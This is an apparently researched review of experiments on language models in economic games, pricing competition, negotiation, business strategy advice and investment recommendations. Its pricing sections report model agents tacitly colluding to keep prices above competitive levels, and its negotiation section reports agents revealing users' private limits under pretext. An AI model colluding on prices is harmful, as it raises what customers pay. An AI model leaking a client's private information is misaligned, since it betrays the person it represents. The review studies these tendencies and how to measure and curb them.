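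The change of role may not be the whole explanation, because the adviser prompt also includes a reminder that Player A wants the highest possible number of points, while the other two prompts state no goal. A model that follows instructions would offer less when given that reminder, whatever its role. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 are more worrying because they received the same reminder and still advised Player A to give up half the pot for nothing in return.

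Araujo and Uhlig avoided this problem in a comparison of two versions of the ultimatum game. In the player's version, the prompt gives the model $10 to divide. In the adviser's version, a user has the $10 and asks the model how much to propose. Neither prompt includes a goal. They varied the pot from $10 to $10,000 and whether the opponent was a person or another AI model.

Advising lowered Llama 3.3 70B's offers by 72 percentage points, from about 92% to about 20% of a $10 pot. It lowered offers by 13 points for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 10 for GPT-5 mini and 5 for Llama 3.2 3B. Gemma 3 27B and Mistral 7B showed no clear change. The change of role alone therefore produced a very large shift in only one of the six models.

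### When the other side can refuse

The six models in this experiment also had to state the smallest share they would accept as the responder. The table shows averages over all pots and opponents.

| Model | Share offered | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 33% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
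| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |

Every model offered more than the minimum it would have accepted. Corazzini and colleagues found a similar pattern in an older and smaller Google model, Gemma 7B, which offered close to half but accepted almost any positive amount. They estimate that its aversion to being ahead (0.54) is stronger than its aversion to being behind (0.45), the reverse of the usual human order. The 0.45 estimate is probably too high, because a player with that weight would refuse $1 out of $10 (1 − 0.45 × 8 is negative). Accepting $1 requires a weight of 0.125 or less.

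This tolerance of low offers seems common. In an experiment by Schwieren and colleagues, 17 open-source models accepted 75% to 92% of offers, while more selfish people were more punitive. A model that negotiates for a client may therefore be easy to push into accepting a bad deal, although these games allow no counter-offers.

Inequality aversion can't explain offers above half, because no positive weights in the formula make them worthwhile. Araujo and Uhlig read the models' explanations and found that most described refusal as the main danger. Mistral 7B, for example, advised a user to keep $1 and offer $9 so that the other side would be likely to accept. In the revised abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they conclude that these offers reflect the risk of rejection.

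Offering nearly everything to avoid rejection makes little sense as a strategy. Even if one responder in ten refused an even split, offering half would earn the proposer 45% of the pot on average, against at most 10% from offering $9 out of $10. The models' own behaviour as responders doesn't justify the worry either. In a $10 game between two AI models, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% of the pot, but as the responder it would have accepted about 2%. The models' explanations may not be the real reasons for their offers, and Araujo and Uhlig warn that a stated rationale doesn't show how the model arrived at a number.

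Offering too little is also a mistake when people can refuse. When GPT-5 mini advised a person playing against another person, it recommended offering about 4% on average. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) note in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* that people often refuse offers below 20%, so a client who followed this advice would often end up with nothing. GPT-5 mini came closest to the textbook answer for selfish players, but that answer is bad advice when the other player isn't selfish.

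Polachek and colleagues compared the ultimatum and dictator games. They gave ten models the instructions from a 2011 experiment in northeast India, adapted them for the dictator game, and asked for 150 answers under each condition. A player who understands the games should offer at least as much when the other player can refuse as when they cannot. Only five models did so consistently, with one exception at the largest stake: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more when the other player could not refuse, which neither fairness nor fear of refusal explains.

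The full DeepSeek-R1 model behaved most like the selfish player assumed in game theory. It gave almost nothing in the dictator game, and its most common offer in the ultimatum game was one rupee, though it often offered more.

The two studies differ on whether models offer a smaller share as the pot grows, as human proposers did in the Indian experiment. Four of the six models that Araujo and Uhlig tested did so, but Polachek and colleagues found a steady decline in only one of their ten, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The studies used different models and prompts, so they don't show how language models in general would divide a large sum.

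### A preference, a wish to look good or a memory

Some dictator game results fit a real preference for equality, since several models gave away about half under all three prompts, whatever the size of the pot. The tilt seems separate from a model's attitude to risk. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (2025), Leng and Nguyen changed the internal activity of several models to make them more or less willing to take risks. This changed the models' patience but had only a weak effect on how they divided money, and that effect differed between models.

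A preference for equal outcomes shouldn't depend on whether the model is playing or advising, or weaken when the model becomes richer. But nine of the ten models that Polachek and colleagues tested made lower offers when an extra sentence told them they had already earned 493 rupees. In the original experiment, people's wealth had no significant effect on their offers.

Another possibility is that alignment training has taught models to give answers that make a good impression. Cook and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Salecha and others in which GPT-4 described its personality as more outgoing and emotionally stable when the context suggested that someone was judging it. The first-person prompt is a rough test of this explanation. Under that prompt the money goes to the user, so models that share to please the user should give the most there. Maverick did, giving the user 20% and Player B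 2%, but Mistral Small 3.1 gave the user 16% and Player B 44%. Pleasing the user may therefore partly explain why some models share, but it can't explain it in every model.

The models may also be repeating the results of published experiments, which they sometimes mention in their reasoning. Offers generally fell when Cook and colleagues disguised the dictator game as a currency trade. The drop could have other causes, because the disguise also removes the idea of sharing, and people also give less to someone more distant from them. Araujo and Uhlig think that recall plays little or no role, but they base this on the models' explanations, and a model could repeat a familiar number without mentioning its source. The offers of 60% or 90% are better evidence for their view, because these don't resemble the usual human results and so can't simply be copied from them.

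The best explanation is probably that the models' habits depend on their role. A model has nothing to spend money on, so it loses nothing by giving away its imaginary $10, and doing so looks kind. When the money belongs to a user who has asked for help, some models protect it. This would explain the behavior of Llama 3.3 70B and the Mistral Small models, but not that of OLMo 2 or Phi 4, which recommended an even split to clients too.

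### Dividing work among employees

The efficiency-equality test by Fish and colleagues is closer to what a manager might delegate, since the model gets no share itself. In each round, the model assigns four tasks of different sizes to four workers, whose productivities are 1, 7, 13 and 19. It has to work out the productivities from the results. A worker's pay depends only on the size of the task, but the company's revenue from a task is its size multiplied by the worker's productivity.

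Suppose the tasks in a round have sizes 20, 40, 60 and 120. If the most productive worker gets the largest task and the least productive the smallest, the company earns 20 + 280 + 780 + 2,280 = 3,360, but one worker earns six times as much as another. If the workers take turns at each size of task, each earns an average of 60 a round, and the company's average revenue falls 29%, to 2,400. In the actual test, equal pay reduces revenue by about 30%.

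The prompt doesn't specify how to weigh revenue against equal pay. In the table, a score of 0 means equal pay and 1 means maximum revenue.

| Model | Score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.74 |
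| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| o4-mini | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 0.03 | 0.96 |

Fourteen of the sixteen models scored 0.23 or lower. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which was also one of the least patient models, is the only one that leaned towards revenue. Revenue is about 100,000 over the 30 rounds, while the gap between the best-paid and worst-paid worker can't exceed 7,200, so the score depends almost entirely on revenue. GPT-4.1 gave up about 30% of the possible revenue, GPT-5 about 23% on average and Gemini 3 Pro Preview about 9%.

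Lack of skill explains little of this, since every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at least 0.92 when given only one goal. The wording may explain more. Few managers would list equal pay as a goal alongside revenue, and a model given both may give most weight to equal pay because the feedback shows when pay is equal but not when revenue has reached its maximum. Araujo and Uhlig cite a 2025 study by Hosseini and Khanna that found models rarely minimise inequality when they allocate resources, so the lean towards equality may not appear in every task.

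To check whether the scores predict anything outside the test, Fish and colleagues compared them with Americans' ratings of the political slant of models' answers, collected in a 2025 study by Westwood and others. Google's models leaned least towards equality, followed by Anthropic's, while OpenAI's earlier models and xAI's Grok leaned most. Raters judged the answers of companies whose models leaned more towards equality to be more favourable to the Democratic Party. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its GPT-5 models showed less political bias than their predecessors. The GPT-5 models also lean less towards equality, scoring 0.21 and 0.23 compared with 0.00 to 0.07 for the earlier models.

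This is the best evidence so far that a tilt in a small economic game reflects something broader about a model. But it comes from comparing four companies' models and from a change over time at one of those companies. The companies' models differ in many other ways, any of which could produce the same ordering. Fish and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. A stronger test would compare many models from the same company.

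## How do language models treat competitors and partners?

Players in the dictator and ultimatum games interact once, whereas competing firms interact repeatedly and can respond to each other's past choices. Economists study this with repeated pricing games, in which charging a high price is profitable only while the rival's price is high too.

### A price game between two firms

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used a standard version of this game. Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 a unit to make, and they set their prices at the same time. Firm 1 sells

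q₁ = 100 × E₁ / (E₁ + E₂ + 1), where E = exp((2 − price) / 0.25)

and the 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm. Profit is the price minus $1, multiplied by the units sold.

If both firms charge the competitive price of $1.47, each earns $22.30 a round, and neither can earn more by changing only its own price. An owner of both firms would charge the joint-profit price of $1.92 for each product and earn $33.75 a round from each. Raising prices from the competitive level to the joint-profit level reduces consumer surplus, the usual measure of what buyers gain from their purchases, by about $39 a round, while the firms' combined profit rises by only $23.

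When two firms both charge $1.92, the price that maximizes their joint profit, either can earn more that round by undercutting the other. If one drops its price to $1.66, it earns about $41 and its rival earns $20. But if both then charge the competitive price from the next round on, the firm that undercut has gained $7.40 once and loses $11.50 in every later round. Undercutting is therefore not worthwhile for any firm that values a dollar of next round's profit at more than about 39 cents. This lets firms keep prices high without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

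### What models charge

In the main experiment, run in December 2023 and January 2024, a separate copy of GPT-4 set each firm's price for 300 rounds. Each copy received past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. It was not given the demand formula or its competitor's identity, and could communicate with it only through prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor.

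"Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models" compared two prompts, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The first repeated that the model should do nothing to undermine profitability. The second suggested trying risky or aggressive prices and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. In 21 runs with each prompt, average prices over the last 50 rounds were above the competitive level. With the second prompt they averaged $1.69, nearly halfway from the competitive price to the price that maximizes joint profit. With the first they were clearly higher, sometimes above $1.92, and profits were close to the maximum. The remark about undercutting gave the model no new information, since GPT-4 agreed in 20 out of 20 trials under either prompt that a lower price usually sells more.

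The models' notes suggest that fear of a price war is part of the explanation. To test this, the researchers reset finished runs to an early round, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Its next price rose by about 4 cents on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. So the plans affect prices, but each effect is small compared with the 22-cent gap between $1.69 and the competitive price.

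Retaliation was weak. When a competitor cut its price by 10 cents, the model cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round with the first prompt, and by 0.2 cents with the second. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer interpret this as a system of reward and punishment. But a firm that dropped its price from $1.92 to $1.66 and kept it there would earn more, even after several rounds of such mild responses. These averages could hide strong reactions to rare, large cuts, but they don't show a threat that would deter a selfish rival from undercutting.

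Newer models don't all behave the same way. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the first prompt with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit was $27.19, but two firms that both charged $1.79 would earn about $32.50 each. The runs must have included unequal prices or prices far from the average, so the model colluded less effectively than its average price suggests. Garra ran both prompts on DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). With the first prompt, prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs but above the joint-profit price in only about 5%. With the second prompt, the average fell below the competitive price.

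### A score for collusion

In *EconEvals*, Fish and colleagues turn the same game into a litmus test. The score is

(average price − competitive price) / (joint-profit price − competitive price)

over the last 50 rounds, with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. Each model played against a copy of itself in 21 runs, or 12 for GPT-4.1. The competency test checks whether the model finds the best price when it has no competitor. The price column converts each score back into dollars and is only approximate.

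| Model | Score | Equivalent price | Competency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | $1.79 | 3 of 3 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | $1.68 | 2 of 3 | 0.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | $1.66 | 3 of 3 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.32 | $1.62 | 3 of 3 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | $1.60 | 0 of 3 | 0.82 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.14 | $1.54 | 3 of 3 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 0.04 | $1.49 | 3 of 3 | 0.94 |

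Each company's newer models scored lower than its older ones, which would benefit customers if the trend continued. But Gemini 2.5 Pro never found the best price on its own, so its score may reflect poor pricing ability more than a tendency to keep prices low. The cut-off at 0 also inflates low scores. A model that ended half its runs 10 cents above the competitive price and half 10 cents below would score about 0.11, so Claude 4 Sonnet's 0.14 could come from prices scattered around the competitive level.

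It is unclear why GPT-5 priced almost competitively while GPT-5.2 charged as much as GPT-4o. Fish and colleagues call the scores preliminary and note that the GPT-5.2 experiment used a higher reasoning setting and a different agent design. Either difference could have affected the prices, so it is too early to say that newer models compete harder.

### Four firms and four different models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. Lee put four firms in the market, which should make collusion harder, and used the cheapest model from each of four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Lee turned reasoning off or set it to its minimum. With four firms, the competitive price is $1.33 and the price that maximises joint profit is $2.05. Lee measured how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the joint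 maximum.

When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79% of the possible profit gain. Gemini firms captured 72% and DeepSeek firms 24%. GPT firms captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the level that maximizes joint profit and they lost too many customers. Their customers still paid high prices, so a low profit score doesn't imply competition.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. On average, mixed markets were about as collusive as single-model markets, and those that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. Only the market with one firm per model was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee also cites a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Firms therefore can't assume they are competing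 just because they buy from different vendors.

In the mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini opened with the highest price, and its rivals charged a few cents less and took its customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. When two firms used GPT-4, one with the first prompt and the other with the second, the firm with the higher price also earned less. A model that keeps its price high can therefore serve its own firm poorly while helping its competitors.

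### Cooperation and retaliation in repeated games

If the two firms in the pricing game could charge only $1.92 or $1.47, they would be playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns $33.75 if both choose the high price and $22.30 if both choose the low one. If only one chooses the low price, it earns about $37 and the other about $12. In a single round, a firm earns more by choosing the low price whatever the other firm does, but if both do so, each earns less than if both had chosen the high price.

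In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play many two-player games against each other and against simple programmed strategies. GPT-4 did well in games of the prisoner's dilemma type, but after its partner had defected once, it defected in every later round. This protects it from exploitation, but it also means that one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. If two such players each defected by mistake in 1% of rounds, their cooperation would last about 50 rounds on average.

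Other models are more tolerant. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Fontana and colleagues in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100 rounds against opponents that defected at different rates. All three were at least as cooperative as people typically are. GPT-4 itself was far milder in the pricing game, barely responding to price cuts. Players can punish a rival slightly by adjusting a price, but not when they can only cooperate or defect, so a model's behaviour in one kind of game is a weak guide to its behaviour in the other.

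Models have more trouble when they need to take turns. In Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other prefers the opera. Two firms that would both gain from a common technical standard, but prefer different ones, face a similar problem. When the game repeats, the obvious solution is to alternate, but Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 failed to match a partner who did so. *FAIRGAME* (2025) repeated the game with models from 2024, and all of them coordinated better over the rounds. By the end, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B mostly failed. Giving the players a "selfish" personality in the prompt sharply reduced cooperation.

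These experiments all used models from 2024 or earlier. The evidence on repeated play from 2026 models comes mainly from pricing games.

### Negotiating for someone else

In a negotiation, a gain for the other side is usually a loss for the client. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for something that costs the seller $60. Any price in between benefits both and determines how they split the $40 surplus.

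*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports a tournament of 15,000 negotiations in which five frontier models each played buyer and seller against every model. The strong models earned a steady share of the surplus, the gap between the two sides' limits, whether the item was cheap or expensive. Weaker models did better only on high-value items, where the surplus was larger. A clumsy offer that could still lead to a deal when the surplus is $40 may end the talks when it is $4.

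A stronger model probably does gain at a weaker one's expense, but strength doesn't explain all the differences in results. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba in supply-chain bargaining. As buyers, all three beat a theoretical benchmark, Gemini by 21.5 percentage points, Qwen3-Max by 15.0 and GPT by 9.5. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to make passive counter-offers based on its costs. These are all top models, so the differences seem to reflect bargaining style more than ability. A supplier whose model bargains passively could lose money on every contract without seeing an obvious mistake.

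In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told models what the other side in a negotiation valued. The models used this information correctly in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. They often conceded what the other side wanted without asking for something valuable in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement. Making the models state a trade before each offer did not make the agreements more efficient. A client may therefore gain more by choosing the opening offer herself than by briefing the model on the opponent.

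A deal can also fail the client in ways that the price doesn't show. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models as personal agents with instructions on privacy and consent, in 1,435 situations each. Depending on the model, the agent represented its user faithfully in 6% to 75% of cases, compared with 92% for a simple rule-based program. When the other side used a pretext to ask for a private fact or the user's limit, the models revealed it in 2% to 56% of cases. In the example above, a seller who learns that the buyer would pay $100 has little reason to accept $80.

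### Generosity or profit?

Models give away half their money in one game and charge customers more than the competitive price in another. A single tendency to cooperate could explain both, because the model's partner in the pricing game is the other firm.

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a firm won't undercut its rival at the price that maximizes their joint profit if its aversion to being ahead has a weight above 0.5, the same threshold as for an even split in the dictator game. A tiny cut from that price barely changes total profit and mainly moves money from the rival to the firm that cuts. A larger cut is even less attractive because it also shrinks the total. Most of the models that Cook and colleagues tested were above the threshold. Two such firms could hold the joint-profit price even in a single round with no threat of retaliation, and their customers would pay more than under competition.

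The available data don't support well the idea that a single cooperative lean makes models both favour equal pay and collude on prices. *EconEvals* scored seven models on collusion and on how they divided work among employees. If the idea were right, the models that most favoured equal pay should have charged the highest prices. Given how the tests are scored, a strong common cause would produce a clearly negative correlation between the two scores, but the correlation is only about −0.09. GPT-4o fits the idea, since it kept pay nearly equal and charged the highest prices. GPT-4.1 favoured equal pay even more but priced only a third of the way to the joint-profit level. Seven models are too few to settle the question, and fairness between employees may differ from fairness towards a rival. Several models also stopped sharing when they advised a client instead of playing for themselves, and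 the models in the pricing test were working for a client.

The instruction to maximise profit probably explains more. Every pricing experiment described here included it, usually with an emphasis on the long run. A patient firm that expects rivals to retaliate against price cuts should keep its price high. Repeating the instruction raised GPT-4's prices. Telling GPT-4 that profit is better earlier than later should have weakened the case for high prices, but its average price stayed at $1.69, and its plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer speculate that any mention of the future made the model think more about it.

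The profit goal alone doesn't determine the price, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 both had to maximise profit and ended up 30 cents apart. Habit may also play a part, as the theme most typical of GPT-4's plans with the first prompt was staying within a range of prices that had been profitable. A single-round version of the game would help separate these explanations, because a purely selfish firm would undercut and a generous one would not. A version with no profit goal would show what the model does by default.

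Telling a model not to collude seems to be a weak remedy. In Garra's experiment, a warning lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Subtracting expected legal damages from the firms' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding another active seller had the strongest effect. Lee reports that in the study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, outside enforcement reduced collusion but a prohibition in the prompt did not. Asking the model doesn't help either. When Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer asked ChatGPT whether its pricing help would lead a seller to collude, it answered no.

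## What do language models recommend when a business asks for strategy?

Every model in the pricing experiments had instructions to maximise profit. A manager who asks for strategic advice often gives a model less information. She may ask whether her company should make the best product or the cheapest one without mentioning what customers will pay, what rivals charge or how much cash the company has left. The model then has to guess the missing facts or answer without them.

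In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (*Harvard Business Review*, March 2026), Romasanta, Thomas and Levina tested seven models on seven strategic tensions, each a choice between two opposed strategies. The models included GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the experiment ran to about 15,000 simulations, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*.

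| Strategic tension | What the company has to choose |
|---|---|
| Differentiation or commoditisation | Sell something distinctive at a higher price, or a standard product at a low one |
| Augmentation or automation | Use AI to help employees with their work, or to do the work instead of them |
| Long term or short term | Invest for later years, or improve this year's results |
| Collaboration or competition | Work with other firms, or try to beat them |
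| Decentralisation or centralisation | Let local managers decide, or decide at headquarters |
| Radical or incremental | Make a large change at once, or many small ones |
| Exploration or exploitation | Look for new products and markets, or earn more from the existing ones |

Almost all the models recommended differentiation, augmentation and a long-term focus. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the study, reports that the models consistently favoured one side in most of the seven tensions. Romasanta and colleagues think the models favour options whose names sound good in current business writing. "Collaboration" sounds good and "hierarchy" sounds bad, which fits the models' lean towards working with other firms and letting local managers decide.

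The exception was the choice between exploration and exploitation. ChatGPT tended to recommend exploration, while other models leaned more towards exploiting what the company already had. Two companies with the same question could therefore get opposite advice if they asked different models.

A model that recommends exploration may not explore much itself. Researchers test this with bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Suppose a shop sells to 5 of every 100 people who see its usual advert, and has shown a new advert to only ten people. It should show the new advert to more people before dropping it, because ten are too few to judge by. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that models explored least where uncertainty made new information most valuable. A model's strategy advice is therefore weak evidence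 of how it would run a product line.

### When the company changes and the advice doesn't

Romasanta and colleagues also varied the prompt by asking open questions, asking for the pros and cons of each option, and describing different companies, such as a start-up and a conglomerate. They expected tailored advice to vary with the situation, but better prompts and richer context had only a limited effect on the advice.

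Whether this is a fault depends on the relevance of the added context. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, distinguish the ability to reach correct conclusions from the stability of those conclusions when irrelevant details change. A good adviser should ignore irrelevant details and respond to relevant ones. Being a start-up doesn't settle whether a company should compete on quality or price, since start-ups have succeeded both ways. A model that gives a start-up and a conglomerate the same answer may only be ignoring an irrelevant detail.

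The evidence on long-term planning is more damaging. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary, models preferred the long term even when short-term measures could decide whether the company survives. A company with three months of cash left needs more cash, however good its ten-year plan is. But newer models respond to a clear deadline in at least one setting, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never missed the two-year deadline that Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave them. Repeating that test with a company about to run out of cash would show whether models still favor the long term when they shouldn't.

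The order of the options could also have distorted the finding. In Buchanan and Foster's menus, position mattered most when the portfolios were nearly equal, and a strategic question without data may be closer to that case. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits* found that, over many choices, small accidental differences between options, such as which one comes first, led to what looked like stable preferences instead of averaging out.

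Suppose a model recommends collaboration 80% of the time when the prompt lists it first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The average of 60% looks like a mild preference for collaboration, but the position has twice as much influence as the option itself. Strong leans, such as those towards differentiation and augmentation, would probably persist if the order changed, but weaker ones may not.

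The names of the options could matter as much as their order. Managers normally use "commoditisation" for something that happens to a company when customers stop seeing any difference between its product and its competitors'. Few would choose it as a plan, so a model that rejects it may be rejecting the word rather than the strategy. Romasanta and colleagues' explanation makes this more likely, because a model that reacts to how a name sounds should change its answer when the name changes. They could test this by offering the same strategy under the name "becoming the lowest-cost producer".

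Running many simulations doesn't solve any of these problems. Spread evenly, 15,000 simulations would give about 300 answers for each model on each tension, enough to rule out chance. But they all cover the same seven pairs of options, and the wording of the question about commoditisation limits what even 300 answers can show about a model's view of low prices.

### When low cost pays

Michael Porter of Harvard Business School defended the strategy that the models recommend against. He argued in *Competitive Strategy* (1980) that a company can beat its rivals by having the lowest costs, offering something distinctive, or concentrating on a narrow group of customers.

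His case for low costs is easiest to see in a price war. Suppose two companies sell identical cement for $100 a tonne, and one makes it for $85 and the other for $92. If competition pushes the price down to $90, the first still earns $5 a tonne and the second loses $2. The first company can wait until its rival gives up, and no advertising campaign would give it the same protection.

Differentiation is profitable when customers will pay more for the difference than it costs to create. If branding adds $4 to the cost of a tonne of cement and builders will pay only $1 more for the brand, the company earns $3 less on every tonne. If a better formula and some advertising add $4 to the cost of a jar of skin cream and customers will pay $15 more, the company earns $11 more on every jar. Low cost tends to win where products are standard, customers compare prices and large factories have lower costs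 per unit, and differentiation where customers care about something other than price and rivals can't quickly copy the difference.

There is a good argument for defaulting to differentiation, though. Several companies in a market can be distinctive in different ways, but only one can have the lowest costs, so in a market of ten, nine would be wrong to bet on being the cheapest. A model that knows nothing about the company asking may therefore be right to guess differentiation. However, a model that has seen the figures would be making a mistake if it recommended differentiation to the cement company with costs of $85.

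The choice between automation and augmentation also depends on figures that the binary question leaves out. Suppose ten clerks, each costing $50,000 a year, check a company's invoices. With an AI assistant that costs $50,000 a year, seven clerks could do the same work, for a total of $400,000. Full automation would cost $200,000 plus the cost of uncaught errors, so it is cheaper if those errors cost less than $200,000 a year. This is plausible for small invoices but much less so for medical bills.

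Fish and colleagues included a competency test in their patience test. A strategy test could do the same by giving each model the costs and prices of a company that should plainly compete on cost. If a model chose correctly there and recommended differentiation only when it had no figures, differentiation would be a reasonable default. A model that recommended differentiation in both cases would be giving bad advice.

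### Recommending both options

When the prompt didn't force a choice, the models often recommended both strategies at once, such as differentiation together with cost leadership. Romasanta and colleagues advise against these hybrid strategies for their lack of focus. Rogelberg reports that ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options instead of choosing one.

Porter called companies that try to do everything "stuck in the middle". For example, a furniture maker might have $10 million to invest. A new factory that would make it the cheapest producer costs $10 million, and a design and advertising campaign large enough for customers to notice costs $8 million. If the company spends $5 million on each, it can't finish the factory, and customers won't notice the campaign. This argument assumes that each strategy needs a minimum investment. Where that isn't true, a company may manage both. Toyota,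 which has long combined low costs with a reputation for reliability, is the usual example.

A model with no information about a company has some reason to refuse a forced choice. It could reply that the answer depends on whether customers will pay more for a better product, and suggest that the manager find out. "Do both" is a worse reply because it recommends a plan without checking whether the company can afford it. It also sounds balanced, so a manager may not notice that it leaves the question unanswered.

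Having more options may make a hybrid strategy more tempting. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* describes a randomised trial in which 305 MBA students considered more strategic alternatives when a model helped them. The extra alternatives are useful to someone who will discard most of them, but a team that dislikes disagreement may put them all in the plan.

The tendency to recommend hybrids also complicates the main result, because the leans towards differentiation and the long term come from prompts that made the model pick one option. Most managers probably ask open questions, and they may get a plan that includes some of everything instead. The experiment doesn't show how the model would divide the budget between the parts. A company has to act on those proportions, so a better test would ask the model to divide $10 million between the two strategies.

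### How well the finding stands up

*Harvard Business Review* is a magazine for managers, and its articles aren't peer-reviewed. *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order* builds on the study, but it proposes a theory of why the leans arise, so it adds little evidence that they exist. The better evidence comes from experiments on different questions.

*CCD-Bench* (2025) gave models decisions on which people from different cultures would favour different answers, all of them legitimate. The models tended to choose answers typical of Nordic and Germanic countries. They often justified their choices by appealing to the future and to performance, but rarely to assertiveness or gender equality. This supports the finding that models lean towards the long term, since it comes from different tasks. But every prompt was in English, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its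 answer.

Other research is more favorable to models as strategists. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (2025), Doshi, Bell and colleagues had language models and human experts rank 60 AI-generated business models in one study and 60 competition entries in another. The language models' individual evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but their combined evaluations produced rankings that tended to resemble the experts'. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), an essay in the journal *Strategy Science*, likewise credits current models with strategic proposals that rival those of experienced professionals, especially for new businesses.

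These results are compatible with the seven-tension study. Combining evaluations removes errors that differ from one model or prompt to the next, but it can't remove a lean that all the models share. Comparing models with experts wouldn't reveal that lean if the experts shared it, and they may well, since they read the same business books that went into the models' training data. Romasanta and colleagues compare a model to a junior consultant who repeats what is popular.

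The finding may not hold for newer models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classified 44% of the findings as expired, meaning that at most a fifth of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened. Eight findings persisted and three grew stronger. Most of these eleven concerned preferences and judgement, while most of the expired findings concerned mistakes that newer models no longer make. The strategy leans are preferences, so they may last longer than the average finding. Repeating the experiment with neutral names for the options and their order reversed would still be worthwhile.

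### Well-known companies as investments

Managers and investors also ask models to name specific companies and products. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025), Zhi, Zhang and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, to recommend stocks, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies, savings accounts and mixed portfolios. They wrote 16,200 prompts combining different budgets, investment terms, risk tolerances, market conditions and preferred categories. Each model answered each prompt five times, for a planned total of 567,000 answers.

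The models consistently favoured Apple and Microsoft, and their preference for particular products persisted under prompts designed to reduce it. Zhi and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when a model recommends every product equally and approaches 1 when a few products receive everything. The average for the amounts invested was about 0.94, roughly what we would see if 6% of the products shared all the money equally.

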